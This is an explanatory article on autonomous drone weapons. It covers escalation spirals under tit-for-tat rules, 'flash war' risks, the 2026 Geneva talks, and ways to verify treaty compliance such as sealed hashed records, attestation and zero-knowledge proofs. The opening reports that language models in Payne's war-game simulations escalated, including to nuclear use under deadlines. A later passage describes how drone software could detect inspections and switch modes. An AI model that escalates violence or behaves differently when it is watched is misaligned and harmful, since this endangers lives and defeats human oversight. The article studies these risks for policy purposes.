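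Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, credit Payne with more careful caveats than most of the headlines about his work. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that the study matters because armed forces already use AI to support decisions. The simulations are most useful for finding dangerous behaviour in such systems. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use in the game is not a forecast, but its change in behaviour under a deadline is a reason to test any military AI adviser with and without one.

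### Why "do not escalate" is hard to specify

The commander of the ten drones might want to add a sixth constraint, "do not escalate". The other five concern what the drones do, but escalation also depends on how the enemy responds. A patrol near the border might persuade the enemy to withdraw, or it might provoke an attack.

In Payne's simulations, opponents reduced their level of violence after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included signals, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical threshold. Restraint did not reliably calm opponents either. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. A rule that always required the milder action would therefore not guarantee a less violent crisis.

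A specification can control only one side's actions. Suppose Red and Blue each give their drone forces the rule "answer a strike in kind, and add a little". Each force must send at least as many drones as the enemy did, and at most 25 per cent more. Both sides hope that the extra drones will deter another attack. Then a software fault causes Blue to attack with 64 drones:

| Strike | Attacker | Most drones the rule allows | Drones sent |
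|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, by accident | – | 64 |
| 2 | Red | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | Blue | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | Red | 125 | 125 |
| 5 | Blue | 156 | 156 |

Every reply satisfies the specification of the side that sends it, and a runtime monitor on either side would approve it. But each strike is about 1.25 times as large as the one before. After n replies, its size is roughly:

64 × 1.25ⁿ

The strikes double in size about every three replies, and the tenth reply involves about 600 drones.

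In general, suppose Red answers each strike with one r times as large, and Blue answers with one b times as large. A reply from each side multiplies the size by r × b, so the exchange shrinks only if r × b is less than 1. If r is 1.25, Blue has to answer with fewer than 80 per cent of the drones that Red sent. Blue can verify its own b but cannot inspect Red's software to find r. It could estimate r from earlier strikes, but Red might take Blue's restraint for weakness and raise r.

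The exchange can grow even if both sides intend only to match the last strike. If each overestimates the strike it has suffered by 10 per cent and matches that estimate, r and b are both 1.1, and the tenth reply is 2.6 times the size of the first strike.

A ceiling is easier to specify. Blue could bar its force from sending more than 100 drones in a day without a new human order. This limit is a safety property of Blue's own behaviour, so a monitor can enforce it whatever Red does. In the example, the limit would stop Blue's second reply and give an officer the chance to discover that the first strike was an accident. But it would not stop Red, and Blue's commander might reject a limit that an enemy could exploit.

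### Flash crashes and flash wars

The exchange between Red and Blue would take ten days at one reply a day, but ten minutes at one reply a minute. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about this difference in speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) draws on the Cold War and on experience with remotely controlled weapons to argue that autonomous weapons will spread easily and fuel an arms race, which will make crises less stable and escalation more likely.

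Crises between autonomous agents are often compared to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon. Defense One (2015) explains that automated trading programs interacted so quickly that they in effect determined their own course. No single program had to malfunction. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war" between military systems. He pointed out that regulators can use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have none.

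Some of the differences between war and trading make war more dangerous. No authority can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once, and a side that pauses alone may lose its forces. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades, but a strike that has killed people cannot be undone.

Another difference makes a flash war less likely. Trades take a fraction of a second, whereas weapons have to travel. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cover ten kilometres, so ten successive replies over that distance would take almost an hour even if both sides decided instantly. That leaves time for officers to intervene, provided they are watching and can recall the drones. Cyberattacks and short-range defences would leave much less time.

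Some people also expect autonomous weapons to make escalation less likely because they reduce the risk to military personnel, an argument described in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. A government has less reason to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a pilot. But governments may also be more willing to send drones into dangerous areas. Neither argument includes a measured rate of accidental escalation, so both rest mainly on reasoning and analogy.

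Defense One recommends keeping a person in the decision process as a "human circuit breaker". Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly distrusted a satellite warning of an American missile attack and did not pass it on to his superiors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a decision to make, but they had only a minute and their training had taught them to trust the system. Time alone is not enough either, since Payne's models escalated even though they wrote long assessments before each move and sometimes noted the danger of a spiral.

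Competition may also push people out of decision-making. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre argued that armed forces do not necessarily want to remove humans, but may feel forced to if an enemy's machines decide faster. A limit on automatic responses would then look like a handicap, even to a commander who understood the risk.

Opponents could still agree on how to handle mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as one way to reduce the risk of inadvertent war. Such an agreement might require Blue to tell Red at once that its first strike was an accident. Red would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a Blue government preparing a second strike could send the same one.

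## The Geneva talks: could one state check another's weapons?

Red would more easily believe that Blue's first strike was an accident if it could check Blue's software or records of the attack. But Blue would not want an enemy to learn how its drones find their targets. States would face the same problem under a treaty on autonomous weapons, because each would want evidence that the others were complying and would have to provide the same evidence about itself.

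Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, although the general law of armed conflict applies to them.

### Two more years of talks

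The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The mandate omits the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

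Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and about 100 states supported binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement because they decide by consensus, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

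Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March. Russia also argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. If states did so, an outsider would have no common standard to check them against.

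Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately drew out the November talks, while the United States looked for a text everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian's account, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying soldiers can be a military objective, but it may be full of civilians by the time a drone reaches it. A tank's status changes far less often, so this limit would remove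 the need for some judgements that software cannot make from a picture.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts can build on a report that they adopted by consensus on 4 September. A July draft had placed more demands on the weapons' developers. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

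Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says it still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

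He had softened that requirement the day before. In the transcript of a 3 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that it is possible. A state could arguably comply by writing a clear manual, even if the officer who launches the drones has never read it.

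The report also requires control and human judgment, and describes how people should exercise them. But RBC-Ukraine says that the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement for a human to check any target found by AI before it is struck. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct human control.

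The report still includes legal reviews of new weapons, but each state would review its own. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the text should require a state to share source code or training data. The summary of the report by In den Bosch mentions no inspections or other checks by outsiders.

### The same drone with and without a human decision

Inspectors under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe could count tanks, and a tank that they counted on Monday was still a tank on Tuesday. Autonomy is harder to count because it is a property of software. Suppose the ten drones attack only when this condition is true:

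target recognised ∧ officer has confirmed

If a programmer deletes the second half, the drones attack without a human decision, but their cameras, computers and motors stay the same. A state could send the new version to thousands of drones overnight and restore the old one before the next inspection.

In den Bosch recorded that the experts' definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even if an officer picks every target. This closes an obvious loophole, but it leaves unclear whether a drone is "capable" of something that one update would add. If it is, almost any armed drone with a camera and a computer could count. If it isn't, a state can comply until just before a war and then install the update.

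### What each check would prove and reveal

Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance, and most of them trade stronger evidence for greater disclosure:

| Method | What it would prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The drones can wait for a human decision | Some of their speed, range and sensor performance |
| Full inspection | What the inspected version of the software can do | How the drones recognise targets and resist jamming |
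| Inspection of one isolated part | The weapon stays locked without a signal from the operator's station | The design of the lock |
| Sealed records | Nobody has altered the record of an attack since the state sealed it | When the state seals records, and everything in the record of a disputed attack |
| Attestation by a security chip | The drone started with an approved version of the software | Which version it runs |
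| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret program passes an agreed check | Almost nothing else |

In a demonstration, inspectors present targets and watch whether the drones wait for an officer's approval, but the drones might behave differently elsewhere. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A drone could likewise switch modes whenever its position matched a test range.

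A full inspection would settle much more, because inspectors with the source code could use model checking to look for any way the drones could attack without authorisation. But an enemy with the same code could work out how to disguise a vehicle from the drones. The inspectors would also have to show that the drones in storage run the code they had examined. If 50 of 1,000 drones carried a forbidden version, checking about 60 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, though inspectors would have to repeat the check after each software update.

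Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests ways to limit what inspectors must examine and keep their findings valid for longer. Designers would put the functions relevant to a treaty in a separate "verification zone" of the system. On a drone, this could be the circuit that releases the weapon. Inspectors would examine the zone and its connections without seeing the software that finds targets, and tamper-resistant hardware would protect the zone after they left. Inspectors could also measure van Eck radiation, the faint signals that electronics emit as they work, because an unexpected pattern may mean a computer is doing something new.

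The verification zone looks like the most practical of these ideas because, like a safety filter, it limits how much anyone has to verify. However, the lock can only detect that a "yes" arrived, not whether a person sent it. A state could leave the drones unchanged and install a program at the operator's station that confirms every target, so the zone would have to include the station too. Measuring emissions is less promising, because emissions can leak secrets and a legitimate update may also change their pattern.

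Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their scheme relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file. In outline, the scheme works like this:

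1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw and ordered.
2. The state keeps the record secret and sends its fingerprint to an international body.
3. If another state questions the attack, the body asks for the record.
4. Inspectors calculate the fingerprint again. If it matches, nobody has changed the record since the state sealed it.

Sealing the records stops a state from rewriting them after an attack goes wrong. But a program could still log a confirmation that an officer never gave before the state seals the record, and the fingerprint would then match the false version. An attack with no sealed record would be evidence of a violation if inspectors could establish whose drone carried it out.

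Remote attestation, which some ordinary computers already use, deals more directly with the overnight update. A security chip takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A remote inspector can then compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. But both sides have to trust the chip. If the drone's owner made it, the owner may have kept a copy of the key and could sign a false fingerprint. If a foreign company made it, the owner may suspect a hidden off switch.

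Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data, could reduce inspectors' need to see the code. A state would send the fingerprint of its program and prove that the matching program passes an agreed check, such as one for the authorisation rule. These proofs take a lot of computing for large programs, and inspectors would still need attestation to know that the drones run that program.

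Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies related ideas to the training of neural networks. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a network during training, so that inspectors could later check how its developer had trained it. The scheme depends on tracking the many specialised chips that very large networks need, so it could miss a drone's network, which may be small enough to train on a few untracked chips.

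### Four seconds in a sealed record

Suppose one of the ten drones destroys a vehicle, and the other side says it was an ambulance. The drones' owner opens its sealed record:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Drone 4 reports a military vehicle, with a confidence of 0.93 |
| 14:02:31 | The operator's screen shows the image and position |
| 14:02:35 | The operator gives drone 4 an authorisation, valid for two minutes |
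| 14:03:20 | Drone 4 attacks |
| 14:03:50 | The station sends the fingerprint of the record |

If the entries were true when the state sealed them, drone 4 held a current authorisation. The entries for the other nine drones would show whether any of them held one at the same time. Investigators could therefore check the authorisation constraint without seeing the drones' code.

Investigators could not tell what the operator understood without questioning him and reconstructing what he already knew. He had four seconds to look at the image. It may have been too blurred to show a red cross, or he may have thought he was approving a closer look. But four seconds could have been plenty if he had been following the vehicle for an hour.

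A larger set of records would help show whether the operator was judging the targets. If he approved 200 in a day, each within four seconds, and never refused one, it would be hard to believe that he was. But the state would have to open all 200 records, which would reveal far more about its operations than a single record would.

The operator might instead have issued one authorisation at dawn for every military vehicle in the area. Ten attacks could then follow, all covered by that one recorded authorisation. Türkiye's reading of the September report appears to allow this, because it permits autonomous functions within limits that a person has approved in advance. A state that wanted a human decision on each target would treat the same record as proof of a violation. No cryptographic method can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the specification should require.

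### National weapons reviews

International law already requires many states to check their own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico argued in the September talks that such reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09.

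A national reviewer can see what a foreign inspector would struggle to obtain, including the source code, the test results and the operators' instructions. The reviewer can also ask operators what they think an authorisation covers. But reviewers work for the state that wants the weapon, and Article 36 does not require the state to publish their findings. Other states may not know whether a review took place.

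Frequent updates also make legal reviews harder, because someone has to decide which changes require a new review. The Pentagon's safety reviews of counter-drone systems raise the same problem. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft of the experts' report, addressed reviews after modifications and a voluntary exchange of practices between states. Sharing practices would show how a state conducts its reviews, but not whether a particular drone passed one.

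A state could make its reviews easier to check later by sending an international body the fingerprints of each software version and its review before deploying that version. This would reveal little beyond how often the software changes. After a disputed attack, the state could disclose both files to show that its lawyers had examined that version beforehand. The fingerprints would not prove that the review was any good, but investigators could read the lawyers' assumptions. If the lawyers had approved the drones on the condition that an officer studies each target for at least 30 seconds, the four seconds in the attack record would show that the operator had not met that condition.
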